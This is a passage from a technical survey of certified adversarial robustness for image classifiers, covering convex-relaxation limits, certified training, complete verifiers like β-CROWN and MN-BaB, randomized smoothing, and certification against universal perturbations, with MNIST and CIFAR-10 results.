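No choice of lines can certify the example beyond ε = 2. The tightest convex description of a single ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by the lines 0 and z. When x = 0, the triangles allow the first unit to output 0 and the second to output ε/2, although the two outputs are always equal in the network. This point satisfies every single-unit constraint, and its margin is 1 − ε/2.

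Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) generalised this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that IBP, CROWN and the other fast verifiers based on linear programming all belong to one family, and that no member can give a better bound than applying the triangle relaxation to every unit. Solving the dual problem, a common way to get bounds with less computation, leads to the same limit.

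They then measured how much the limit matters. Computing the best possible bound required solving optimisation problems for every neuron in a network, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The results below, converted from error to accuracy, are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The ordinary network is the same at all three radii, while each of the others was trained for the radius shown.

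| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified, best triangle bound | Certified, fast linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 97.95% | 89.94% | 73.59% | 64.89% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 97.95% | 79.63% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 97.95% | 46.63% | 2.05% | 0.61% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 96.67% | 84.14% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 95.91% | 86.61% | 82.76% | 81.68% |
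| Certified | 0.3 | 60.78% | 42.71% | 39.83% | 33.15% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 32.03% | 18.15% | 16.38% | 12.11% |

For the ordinary network, the best bound in the family certifies three quarters of the images at radius 0.02 and almost none at 0.05. Accuracy under attack also falls, but only by about half. Some of the missing certificates are definitely due to the method, because at 0.02 an exact solver with a one-hour limit proved 86.52% of the images robust, 13 percentage points more than the triangle bound. At 0.05 the solver proved only 5.96% robust, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere between that and the 46.63% that survive PGD.

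Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest safe radius for ten images per dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius.

The barrier doesn't apply to every efficient method. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but considers that neuron's inputs jointly, and reports a fast algorithm that beats the best possible triangle bound. This would not help with the duplicated ReLUs, since each has only one input. Multi-neuron relaxations would help, because they describe the possible outputs of several units together and, in the example, include the constraint that the two outputs are equal.

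### What a network could achieve in principle

Salman and colleagues tested existing networks. Perhaps other networks compute the same answers in a form that simple bounds can certify. Some theorems support this possibility, and others count against it.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves limits on IBP even for points on a line. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels. Neighbours are D = 2 apart, so the geometric limit D/2 is 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly at every radius below 1. But if the network must score exactly 1 or −1 on each point, IBP cannot prove any such network robust at radius α for 2/α + 5 or more points (with 2/α rounded up). IBP therefore fails for nine or more points at half the geometric limit, and for 25 or more at a tenth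 of it.

Computed bounds fail early because imprecision accumulates along the line. The score has to reverse direction between one point and the next, and each reversal needs more ReLU units. A unit that switches on as x increases stays on for all later points. The units' contributions cancel in the real score, but the absolute values of their weights add up in IBP's half-width, so the range at one of the two end points eventually includes zero.

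This result does not apply to deeper networks, but a more general result in the same paper does. For a dataset of only three points, there is no ReLU network, of any depth or shape, for which IBP can certify every interval up to the boundary between the classes.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* extends the analysis to tighter methods. For functions of one variable, linear relaxation can be exact on some network for every convex piecewise linear function, which IBP cannot, and multi-neuron relaxation can be exact for every piecewise linear function. With two variables, all single-neuron relaxations fail on something as simple as the larger of x and y. The natural network for it is

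$$\max(x,y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$$

If a network computes max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y), and x and y both range from 0 to 1, the true maximum output is 1. IBP gives an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation gives y + (x − y + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box, even though comparing the endpoints of the two input ranges gives the exact output range.

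These limits apply to exact bounds, but a certificate only needs a bound that is good enough. Baader and colleagues proved in 2019 that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and any error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network for which IBP returns the function's range on every box to within δ. The result also holds for tighter relaxations.

For a finite set of images, the theorem implies that there is no fundamental obstacle to certification with IBP at any radius ε below D/2. With the nearest-neighbour scores from the previous section, every margin within ε of a data point is at least D − 2ε, even if one bounds the two scores separately. Choosing δ below half of that keeps every margin positive, so some ReLU network has 100% certified accuracy on the data using only IBP. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for three points, because certifying every interval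 up to the class boundary would include intervals on which the score comes arbitrarily close to zero, where any fixed δ is too large.

The theorem is of little practical help. Its proof builds the network from small bumps on a grid that covers the input space. For an MNIST image, a grid with only two values per pixel has 2^784 points, or about 10^236. Baader and colleagues give no method of training such a network and leave open how large it must be. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into a form that IBP can analyse is NP-hard. So the expressivity results don't explain a certified accuracy of zero at 8/255, which is more likely because nothing in ordinary training favours networks with tight bounds.

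### Training networks for their bounds

Certified training includes the computed bounds in the training objective. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) describes the basic method. For each training image, IBP computes a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on each wrong class's score. The program computes the usual training loss from these bounds instead of the actual scores, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The perturbation radius starts at zero and grows to its target during training, because the bounds on an untrained network would otherwise be too loose to learn from.

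Lowering this loss reduces both effects of a large radius. The network can shrink the absolute weights that widen the ranges, and it can keep units' inputs away from zero so that fewer units are unstable. This makes a large difference to verification. In the results by Salman and colleagues at ε = 0.1, the best triangle bound certified 82.76% of images on the network with certified training, where exact verification gave 85.55%, and 38.41% on the adversarially trained network.

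Surprisingly, training with loose intervals works better than training with tighter relaxations. Baader, Müller and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to optimise because they make it discontinuous or too sensitive to changes in the weights.

One kind of bound can also work well on a network where another does not. Maleki and colleagues describe an MNIST network trained with semidefinite programming, which is slower than linear programming but usually gives tighter bounds. A different semidefinite verifier certified 22% of the images. Running a fast linear verifier first raised this to 36%, against an upper limit of 48%, and cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes. Part of the gain came from images on which the semidefinite verifier had failed to converge.

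Certified training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. A network with small weights and few unstable units can't fit the data as closely, and Nurlanov and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to this excessive regularisation. They reduced it by training on each image at the largest radius that IBP could already certify for it, instead of using one radius for all images. Among CIFAR-10 networks with 75% clean accuracy, this raised the average certified radius from 9% to 18% of the largest radius they considered.

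More recent methods mix the interval loss with a loss on adversarial examples. Melis and colleagues gave the interval loss a weight of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but 0.5 at 8/255. In their tests on another dataset, reducing this weight raised clean accuracy steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

### Certified accuracies in 2026

Melis and colleagues' method has the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in their 2026 comparison. They guided the certified network with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, called the teacher in the table.

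| Dataset and radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Teacher's clean accuracy | Teacher's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 98.85% | 99.43% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 79.21% | 88.67% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 53.69% | 73.55% | 41.99% |

At 8/255, certified accuracy is less than one percentage point below accuracy under attack, so looseness in the final proof barely lowers certified accuracy on these networks. The larger loss comes from training the networks to have tight bounds, which lowered clean accuracy by 20 points and accuracy under attack by about 5. On MNIST at 0.3, this training barely lowered clean accuracy, and the certified network was slightly more accurate under attack than its teacher.

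Like the ℓ∞-distance networks of the previous section, SortNet limits by construction how fast its outputs can change. It is still ahead at 8/255, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy. It is behind at the other two radii, with certified accuracy of 93.40% on MNIST and 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has improved slowly. In 2019, Baader and colleagues gave 32.04% as the best result, from an IBP-trained network with 49.49% clean accuracy. The best certified accuracy for a ReLU network in 2026 is less than four points higher.

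The margins over competing methods are smaller still. The new method beats the best earlier ReLU result by 0.03 points on MNIST at 0.3, by 0.48 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 0.32 at 8/255. Melis and colleagues repeated the 8/255 experiment with three training seeds and got a mean of 35.78% (standard deviation 0.15). One rival method had a mean of 35.05% (standard deviation 0.90), so any single run of it is weak evidence of which method is better.

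This spread is much smaller than the 28.9 points that Le and Cao found for MNIST networks at ε = 0.007. Their networks were trained in the ordinary way, and the radius was in the middle of the range where certified accuracy collapses. At that radius, small differences in the weights probably determine whether an image's bound is just above or just below zero. On a second dataset, photographs of the Martian surface with and without frost, the spread was likewise greatest at the largest radius they tested, 0.0009, where the mean certified share had fallen to 39.1%.

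### MNIST at a radius of 0.4

Researchers have also tried to certify MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, close to the radius of 0.5 at which the mid-grey image limits every classifier to 11.35% accuracy. The small network that Salman and colleagues tested at 0.4 was already nearly trivial, with an exact worst-case accuracy of 16.83%. The fast linear bound certified 12.11%, less than one point above the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the digit 1.

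That result is due more to the small network and early training method than to the radius. Later methods, such as CROWN-IBP, which combines interval and linear bounds during training, certified most of the test digits at 0.4. This is geometrically possible at least for the threes and sevens that Bhagoji and colleagues studied, where the lowest possible error is still almost zero at that radius. So on MNIST, suitably trained networks have useful certificates at most of the radii where any classifier could.

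The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes allow a radius of up to 27/255, but the best certified accuracy is about 40% at 8/255, less than a third of that radius. Tighter verification of the same networks would add little, because attacks already succeed on nearly all the images that lack certificates. Raising certified accuracy would require networks that are more robust and whose robustness a verifier can still prove.

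## Exact verifiers and randomized smoothing at large radii

Fast verifiers miss certificates because they relax every unstable neuron. Complete verifiers recover these certificates by splitting the problem into cases until no relaxation is left. Randomized smoothing needs no relaxation because it treats the network as a black box. Both can certify classifiers for which fast bounds prove almost nothing. At large ℓ∞ radii, however, complete verifiers either find real counterexamples or run out of time, and smoothing needs so much noise that it obscures most of the image.

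### Branch and bound

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced β-CROWN, one of the two complete verifiers that Zeng and colleagues name. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, introduced the other, MN-BaB. Both use a method called branch and bound:

1. Attack the image first. If the attack finds a wrong answer in the ball, the image has no certificate and the work is over.
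2. Otherwise, compute a lower bound on the margin by linear relaxation. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
3. If it is not, pick an unstable neuron and make two cases, one where the neuron's input z is at least zero and one where it is negative. The ReLU is exactly linear in each.
4. Compute a bound for each case, and split again wherever the bound is not positive.
5. Stop when every case has a positive bound, when some input in the ball gives a negative margin, or when time runs out.

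The β in β-CROWN is a multiplier that lets the fast bound use the assumption that defines each case. In the case where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the margin cannot raise it for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on the difference is also a lower bound on the margin. For example, if the margin is z + 0.5 and the computed range of z is −1 to 1, the plain bound is −0.5. With β = 1, the z cancels and the bound becomes 0.5.

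With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k cases. Once the verifier has split all k neurons, the network is linear in every case and the bounds are exact, so the method is complete. It is practical only if most cases get a positive bound long before all k neurons are split.

The example with 100 pairs of duplicated ReLUs shows how quickly the number of cases can grow with the radius. Its true margin is always 1, but linear relaxation lowers the bound by ε/2 for every pair. Splitting one unit of a pair fixes the sign of its input, which also settles the other unit and recovers the ε/2. With s pairs split, the bound is 1 − (100 − s)ε/2, and each combination of signs is a separate case.

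| ε | Pairs to split | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.025 | 21 | 2.1 million |
| 8/255 | 37 | 137 billion |
| 0.1 | 81 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

On one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN processed an average of about 208,000 branches in 118 seconds, or roughly 1,800 a second. At that speed, the proof would take about 20 minutes at ε = 0.025 and two and a half years at ε = 8/255, even though no perturbation of any size can change this network's prediction.

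MN-BaB reduces the number of cases by adding multi-neuron constraints, which would prove the example without any splitting. On two CIFAR-10 networks, Ferrari and colleagues found that these constraints cut the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They cut it by a further factor of 10 to 100 with a better rule for choosing which neuron to split.

### How many images complete verifiers decide

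The table compares linear bounds without splitting to the best result with splitting. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, who used 200 test images, and the last two from Ferrari and colleagues, who used 100. All four networks had adversarial training. An image is undecided if it has no certificate but the attack fails on it.

| Network | ε | Certified without splitting | Certified with splitting | Accuracy under attack | Undecided |
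|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 0.3 | 1.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 21.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet6-A | 1/255 | 30% | 55% | 75% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet6-B | 1/255 | 58% | 67% | 71% | 4% |

The first row is the clearest case of a misleading near-zero result. At a radius of 0.3, the fast bound certified 1% of the images, but a complete verifier that averaged 21 seconds per image certified 70.5% on the same network. Most of the images that the fast bound failed to certify were therefore robust at that radius.

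Training matters as much as the verifier. The two ResNet6 networks have the same architecture, but ResNet6-B was trained against larger perturbations, and only 4% of its images remained undecided. A deeper network, ResNet8-A, was much harder to verify. At 1/255, a single brightness step, MN-BaB certified 23% of its images and the attack failed on 70%, so nearly half remained undecided.

Few experiments vary the radius while keeping the network fixed. On the ordinary MNIST network of Salman and colleagues, the undecided share rose from 3.4% at ε = 0.02 to 40.7% at 0.05. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, timed an older complete verifier, MIPVerify, on an MNIST network with 3,604 ReLUs. It needed about 2 hours per hundred images at 0.05 and 27.9 hours at 0.1. (The images at 0.05 were all of one digit at a time, and those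 at 0.1 were mixed, so the comparison is rough.)

At radius 0.1, MIPVerify certified 69 of the 88 correctly classified images and showed that the other 19 were not robust. DeepZ, a fast method, certified 56. Of the 32 images it did not certify, 13 were therefore robust and 19 were not. Only a complete search or a successful attack can settle whether one of these images is robust.

The share of undecided images should fall again at still larger radii, because attacks succeed on nearly every image. Intermediate radii are the hardest for a complete verifier, since the ball is large enough to make many neurons unstable but may not contain an adversarial example.

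### Why the worst case is exponential

A complete verifier that is always fast probably does not exist. Interval verification of ReLU networks means proving bounds on the output for all inputs in a box. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists this problem as co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

One of Wurm's constructions shows the connection. It turns a formula with n true-or-false variables and m clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions holds, into a small ReLU network with one input per variable. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the network's output is the number of satisfied clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the 0s and 1s they round to.

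We can define a margin as m − 1/2 minus this output. The margin is positive for every input with coordinates between 0 and 1 exactly when no assignment satisfies all m clauses. These inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point whose coordinates are all 0.5. A certificate for that point at radius 1/2 would therefore prove that the formula has no solution, and any counterexample would reveal a solution.

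Larger first-layer weights give the same problem in a smaller ball, so a small radius does not guarantee an easy proof. Small radii are easier in practice because fewer neurons are unstable. Wurm also reports a result by Soltanalian that, even with random noise on every weight, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time unless NP is contained in BPP, which most computer scientists doubt.

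Searching for a backdoor trigger is harder still, because it means determining whether one pattern can succeed on many inputs at once. Wurm proves that if trigger pixels can take only a fixed set of values, this problem is one level above robustness certification in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems by difficulty. Polynomially many robustness checks therefore can't solve it in general unless the hierarchy collapses, which would be a major surprise.

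These worst-case results leave room for large improvements on networks that people use. Current work concentrates on searching fewer cases. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the choice of neuron to split as the key to scaling, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes a search tree that grows exponentially.

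### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, called the base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, asks the base classifier for an answer, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this class has a probability of at least p, above 1/2, the smoothed answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

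$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the distribution below it. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16.

In the proof, the base classifier that an attack δ would hurt most is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to δ and at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. The attack shifts the noisy images towards the boundary, which lowers the probability of the original class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This probability stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ < R.

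Smoothing works with networks far too large for complete verifiers because its proof doesn't depend on the network's layers. In 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

### Converting the radius to ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has corners at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre, where d is the number of pixel values. A smoothing certificate with ℓ2 radius R covers the ball only if it covers the corners, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is R/√d. This conversion is exact for the four-pixel classifier. Smoothing leaves that classifier unchanged, with an ℓ2 radius of 1.4/2 = 0.7, and dividing by √4 gives 0.35, the true limit.

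On real images, √d is much larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a standard ImageNet input has 150,528, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66/255 on ImageNet. The 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 0.5 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of about a third of a brightness step, which is smaller than any possible change to an ordinary 8-bit image.

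Cohen and colleagues also proved that for every perturbation with ℓ2 length greater than R, some base classifier has the same class probabilities but its smoothed prediction changes under that perturbation. The corners of any ℓ∞ ball larger than the converted one lie farther than R from its center, so Gaussian noise and class probabilities alone cannot certify a larger ℓ∞ radius.

Sampling also limits the radius, because p has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if the classifier gives all n copies the same answer, we can't conclude that p is 1. If the certificate may be wrong with probability α, the best lower bound on p is α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this gives a maximum ℓ2 radius of about 3.8σ. In the experiments on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the maximum was 0.95, so certified accuracy fell from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at 1.0.

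The noise required for a given ℓ∞ radius is therefore at least ε√d/3.8:

| ε | Smallest σ on CIFAR-10 | Smallest σ on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 51 |

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 7.3 hides almost everything in the image. Even the average of a colour channel over the whole 32 × 32 image would be uncertain by about 0.23.

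Taking more samples barely increases the maximum radius that can be certified. Raising it to 5σ takes about 24 million samples, or an hour per CIFAR-10 image at the speed Cohen and colleagues report. With σ = 1, certifying ε = 0.5 would take more than 10^169 samples, even for a base classifier that returns the same class for every input.

In 2019, randomized smoothing already gave nearly trivial certificates on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Certifying that radius with smoothing requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best network certified 14% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, so no network certified more than that at 1.74, and a constant classifier achieves 10%. At 2/255, smoothing certified at least 43%, which is far from trivial but well below the 65.08% that Melis and colleagues reached in 2026 with certified training.

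A larger d does not always mean a smaller ℓ∞ radius, because the limit is how much noise the classifier can tolerate relative to √d. If a picture doubles in height and width without gaining detail, a classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. It can then tolerate twice the σ, so R doubles along with √d and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Cohen and colleagues similarly note that high-resolution images tolerate more noise.

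### Other kinds of noise

In 2020, Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Greg Yang and colleagues (in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*) published impossibility results on whether a different noise distribution would suit the ℓ∞ norm better. A short argument shows the basic obstacle. It assumes that the noise η has finite variance, averaging σ² per pixel, and that the certificate uses only class probabilities and must hold for every base classifier. The noise can otherwise have any distribution, and its values at different pixels can depend on each other.

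1. Give each pixel a sign, +1 or −1, and let s be the list of signs. Over all possible lists, the variance of the signed sum s·η averages dσ², because the terms that link different pixels cancel. Some list therefore has a variance of at most dσ².
2. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign shifts this sum by dε.
3. Let the base classifier answer A if the signed sum is less than dε/2 above its usual value for the image, and B otherwise. By Chebyshev's inequality, the noise alone moves the sum by dε/2 or more with a probability of at most q = 4σ²/(dε²).
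4. The probability of A is therefore at least 1 − q without the attack and at most q with it. If q is below 1/2, the smoothed answer changes.

So no such certificate can cover ε if it relies only on a lower bound on p of 1 − q or less. For p = 0.99, σ has to exceed ε√d/20. On ImageNet, certifying ε = 8/255 then requires σ above 0.61 with any noise, and ε = 0.5 requires σ above 9.7. This requirement is weaker than the one for Gaussian noise, and it weakens further as p approaches 1, but for a fixed p it also grows with √d.

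The argument relies on a base classifier built to detect one particular sign pattern, which a real network may not resemble. Using more information about the network could rule out this classifier and improve the certificate, but it would give up some of smoothing's main advantage, which is that it requires almost no such information.

### A robust classifier with a tiny certificate

A certificate that uses only p can also be arbitrarily small even when the smoothed classifier is robust at every radius. Cohen and colleagues give an example in their Proposition 6. The input is a single number, the noise has σ = 1, and the base classifier outputs −1 between −t and t and 1 everywhere else.

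With t = 0.613, a noisy copy of the input 0 falls in the middle interval 46% of the time, so class 1 wins with p = 0.54 and the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.54), or about 0.1. Moving the input away from 0 makes the middle interval less likely, so class 1 wins everywhere and the true radius is infinite. As t increases toward 0.674, the certified radius approaches 0.

The smoothed classifier in this example is constant, as any classifier with an infinite radius must be, but the certificate can also be loose when the smoothed classifier is not constant. If the base classifier also outputs −1 for all inputs above 100, the smoothed classifier outputs both classes and its true radius at 0 is about 100, while the certificate is still about 0.1. For linear classifiers, by contrast, the smoothing certificate always equals the true ℓ2 radius.

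### What each trivial result means

| Result | What it shows about the classifier | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A fast bound is below zero | Nothing | A tighter verifier, or training for better bounds |
| A complete verifier finds a counterexample | It is not robust on that image | A different classifier, if the radius is below the geometric limit |
| A complete verifier runs out of time | Nothing certain | More time, multi-neuron constraints, or fewer unstable neurons |
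| The smoothing radius is below ε | Nothing certain | A base classifier that tolerates more noise, more samples, or a certificate that uses more than p |

Zeng and colleagues certified no MNIST images at 8/255, but they used fast bounds, so some of those images may be robust, like the 13 robust images that DeepZ failed to certify.

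## Certifying against one perturbation shared by all inputs

The sample-wise impossibility argument assumes the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for every image. An attacker limited to one universal perturbation is weaker, because a change that turns a particular dog into a cat may do little to a picture of a ship. Certified accuracy can therefore be higher against universal perturbations, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. But one shared perturbation of unlimited size can still make every classifier trivial, and computed certificates fall to zero at much smaller sizes.

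### Two inputs that no single perturbation can break

Suppose a classifier takes one number as input and outputs A if the number is positive and B if it is negative. Its two test inputs are 1, which belongs to class A, and −1, which belongs to class B. Adding the same perturbation δ to both inputs changes their margins to 1 + δ and 1 − δ.

With ε = 2, an attacker who can choose a different δ for each input can cause both to be misclassified. A δ of −2 lowers the first margin to −1, and a δ of 2 lowers the second to −1, so sample-wise certified accuracy is 0%. But the two margins always add up to 2, so for any shared δ at least one of them is 1 or more. Universal certified accuracy is therefore 50%, even if δ has no limit.

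A complete sample-wise verifier can't prove this result, however long it runs. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* explains that such a verifier checks each input separately, and each input does have a counterexample when considered alone. The proof has to consider both inputs together.

The 50% is still trivial, since a classifier that always answers A achieves it too. With an unlimited perturbation, no classifier on any dataset can do better than always answering with the most common class.

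### Why an unlimited shared perturbation leaves only trivial results

Suppose a dataset has n images with d pixel values each, all between 0 and 1, and x + δ may leave that range. The proof lets the attacker choose δ at random from a very large box:

1. Draw every coordinate of δ uniformly between −R and R. For an image x, the perturbed image x + δ is then spread evenly over the same box, shifted by x.
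2. The shift is at most 1 along each coordinate, so for large R the shifted box almost coincides with the original. At most a share d/(2R) of it lies outside.
3. Let w_c be the share of the original box on which the classifier answers c. An image of class c gets the right answer with a probability of at most w_c + d/(2R), whatever the image looks like.
4. Let p_c be the share of class c in the dataset. The average accuracy over all δ in the box is then at most Σ p_c w_c + d/(2R). The weights w_c add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted mean of the class shares and can't exceed the largest of them.
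5. At least one δ in the box gives an accuracy no higher than this average.

The worst shared perturbation therefore reduces accuracy to at most the largest class share plus d/(2R). On n images, accuracy and class shares are multiples of 1/n, so once d/(2R) is below 1/n, accuracy is at most the largest class share. For an infinite population, the upper bound on accuracy approaches that share as R grows.

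In the two-input example, the average accuracy is 1/2 + 1/(2R), which is 75% at R = 2 and 55% at R = 10. A classifier that gives varied answers can also do worse than a constant one. If 60% of the inputs belong to class A and the classifier answers A on 30% of every large box, its average accuracy tends to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%, whereas always answering A gives 60%.

For additive perturbations, this confirms Zeng and colleagues' remark that any certification procedure needs some constraint. But the proof gives little information about the smallest R at which certificates become trivial. For the 10,000 MNIST test images, it guarantees a trivial result only when R exceeds about 3.9 million times the full pixel range.

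### Clipping pixels to their valid range

An ordinary image file can't store a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. If the attacker clips x + δ to the range from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 is enough to make all images identical, because adding 1 to every pixel turns every image white. The classifier then gives them all the same answer, so its accuracy is the fraction of images that belong to that class.

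The attacker can also add 1 at some pixels and subtract 1 at the others, which, after clipping, turns every test image into the same black-and-white picture of the attacker's choice. If the classifier recognises at least one black-and-white 5, the attacker can use that picture to lower its accuracy on MNIST to 8.92%, because 892 of the 10,000 test images are fives. The standard backdoor trigger that Zeng and colleagues tested has an ℓ∞ norm of exactly 1, so with clipping, no method can give a useful universal certificate for an ℓ∞ ball that contains it.

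The sample-wise threshold of 1/2 does not apply to a shared perturbation. That threshold exists because an attacker can turn any image mid-grey, but doing so requires brightening dark pixels and darkening bright ones. A shared perturbation that brightens a black pixel to grey leaves a white pixel white. After the same change δ, a black and a white pixel still differ by 1 − |δ|, so they become identical only when |δ| reaches 1.

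At ε = 1/2, a classifier's accuracy can exceed the largest class share under every shared perturbation. Take three images of two pixels each, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all of different classes. The classifier answers with the class of the nearest image in ℓ∞ distance, so at this radius it can only make mistakes on ties. It assigns the grey image (0.5, 0.5) to the class of (0, 1), any other tie between (0, 0) and (1, 0) to the class of (1, 0), and any other tie between (0, 0) and (0, 1) to the class of (0, 0). Every shared perturbation then leaves at least two of the three images correctly classified. Against sample-wise attacks at the same radius, no classifier can guarantee more than one correct classification.

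Overlapping balls generally limit universal certificates less than sample-wise ones. In the sample-wise case, two images x and z of different classes conflict at their midpoint if their balls overlap. But x reaches the midpoint through the perturbation (z − x)/2, and z reaches it through the opposite one. A universal attacker has to apply the same perturbation to every image, and a perturbation that causes an error on one image may not cause errors on the others. The pairing method of Bhagoji and colleagues counts sample-wise conflicts, so it doesn't give an upper bound on universal accuracy.

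These limits are upper bounds, and a classifier can fall well below them. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, with odd numbers in class A and even numbers in class B, and the classifier rounds its input and predicts the class from whether the result is odd or even. Adding 1 to every input makes all ten predictions wrong, so the classifier's universal accuracy at ε = 1 is zero, while a constant classifier would keep 50%.

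### Searching for the worst shared perturbation

For a fixed list of images, the exact universal problem is to decide whether some δ causes at least a given number of errors. By the general argument in Wurm's paper, a question with a single "there exists" is in NP, so this problem is in the same broad complexity class as the single-image problem, even though the images share δ. In Wurm's harder trigger problem, the pattern must work on every input in a region.

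The exact problem is much larger in practice. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can describe a ReLU network exactly, but it may need an integer variable for each ReLU on each image. For 100 images and a network with 3,604 ReLUs, that is up to 360,400 integer variables.

Zeng and colleagues replace the network by linear bounds before they set up the program. For each image i and each wrong class j, auto_LiRPA computes a linear lower bound on the margin,

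$$m_{ij}(x_i+\delta)\ \ge\ a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}\qquad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

A sample-wise verifier would now take the worst δ for each bound separately, which gives b − ε‖a‖₁. Zeng and colleagues keep δ as a common variable instead and search for the δ that leaves the fewest images certified:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{\,i:\ \min_{j}\,\big(a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}\big)>0\Big\}$$

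Here # counts the images that satisfy the condition. In the MILP, one yes-or-no variable per image records whether it stays certified, and others record which wrong class has the highest score relative to the correct class. With 100 images and ten classes, there are 1,000 integer variables, regardless of the network's size.

In the two-input example, the linear bounds are the margins themselves, 1 + δ and 1 − δ. The sample-wise calculation gives 1 − 2 = −1 for both, so it certifies neither input. No δ makes both bounds negative, so the program returns the correct 50%.

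### Why the search returns zero at large radii

Sharing the perturbation reduces the loss from the term ε‖a‖₁, since one δ can't be the worst direction for every image at once. It doesn't stop b from falling as ε grows, because each bound still has to hold over the whole ball of radius ε.

At δ = 0 the bound equals b, so the program counts any image with a negative b as misclassified, even when the image is unchanged. Zeng and colleagues' certified figure therefore cannot exceed the share of images whose values of b are all positive. If every image has a negative b, the program can return 0% at δ = 0, even though running the network on the clean images would show that it classifies them correctly.

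The two-input example shows this if we add the 100 pairs of duplicated ReLUs from the section on computed bounds, each pair on its own pixel. The two ReLUs in each pair cancel exactly, so the true margins are still 1 + δ and 1 − δ, where δ is now the change to the first pixel. The true universal accuracy is 100% for ε below 1 and 50% for ε of 1 or more. But the linear bounds become 1 + δ − 50ε and 1 − δ − 50ε. At ε = 8/255, b is about −0.57 for both inputs, and the program returns zero.

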